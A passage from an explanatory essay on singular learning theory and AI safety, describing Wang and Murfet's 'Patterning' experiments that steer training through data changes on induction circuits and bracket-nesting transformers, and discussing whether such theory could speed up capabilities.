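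Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this in reverse. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the network's measured properties by dμ = χ·dh. Solving for dh gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ. They tried this on a language model with three million parameters, targeting its induction circuit, which completes a phrase by copying what followed the same word earlier. When they removed the relevant tokens from the loss, the circuit's attention heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the weight, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. The method's contribution is a way to find the relevant tokens from measurements of the network, since it isn't surprising that a model deprived of repeated phrases fails to learn to repeat them.

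Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, using data on which counting the opening and closing brackets also gave perfect accuracy. The models should therefore favor the rule with the lower LLC. To test this, Wang and Murfet added sequences chosen to raise the LLC of one rule or the other, trained 100 models on each dataset, and tested them on sequences where the two rules give different answers.

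| Training data | Aim | Average accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
| Extra "almost nested" sequences | Make nesting more complex | 0.4% |
| Extra "almost equal" sequences | Make counting more complex | 50% |

All 100 models in the second row learned to count. Steering towards nesting, the intended rule, worked less well. It was meant to work by raising the LLC of counting, but the added sequences lowered the LLC of both rules, and that of nesting by more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes tiny ones. Still, they derived these interventions from the posterior, and the interventions shifted SGD's results in the predicted direction, which is some evidence that SGD and the posterior are related.

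The method takes a lot of compute, and Wang and Murfet say that the link between such measurements and safety properties needs further study. In reinforcement learning, one could vary the rewards or the starting situations instead of the text. Elliott and colleagues list this as future work, along with studying language models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Could the theory speed up capabilities?

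A theory that helps developers control training could also help them build more powerful systems sooner. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that he remained very uncertain about this trade-off. If scaling up existing methods is enough to reach dangerous systems, he thought, SLT adds little to the risk. If progress stalls until somebody understands learning better, SLT might provide that understanding, and he would have to reconsider. He leaned towards continuing, because capabilities had so far needed "essentially no theory" while alignment might well need some.

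In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI to the steam engine, which needed a science to prevent disasters. Such a science could also make AI more capable, just as thermodynamics made engines more efficient. Patterning has the same double use on a small scale. The same experiment used it both to suppress the induction circuit and to make it form faster.
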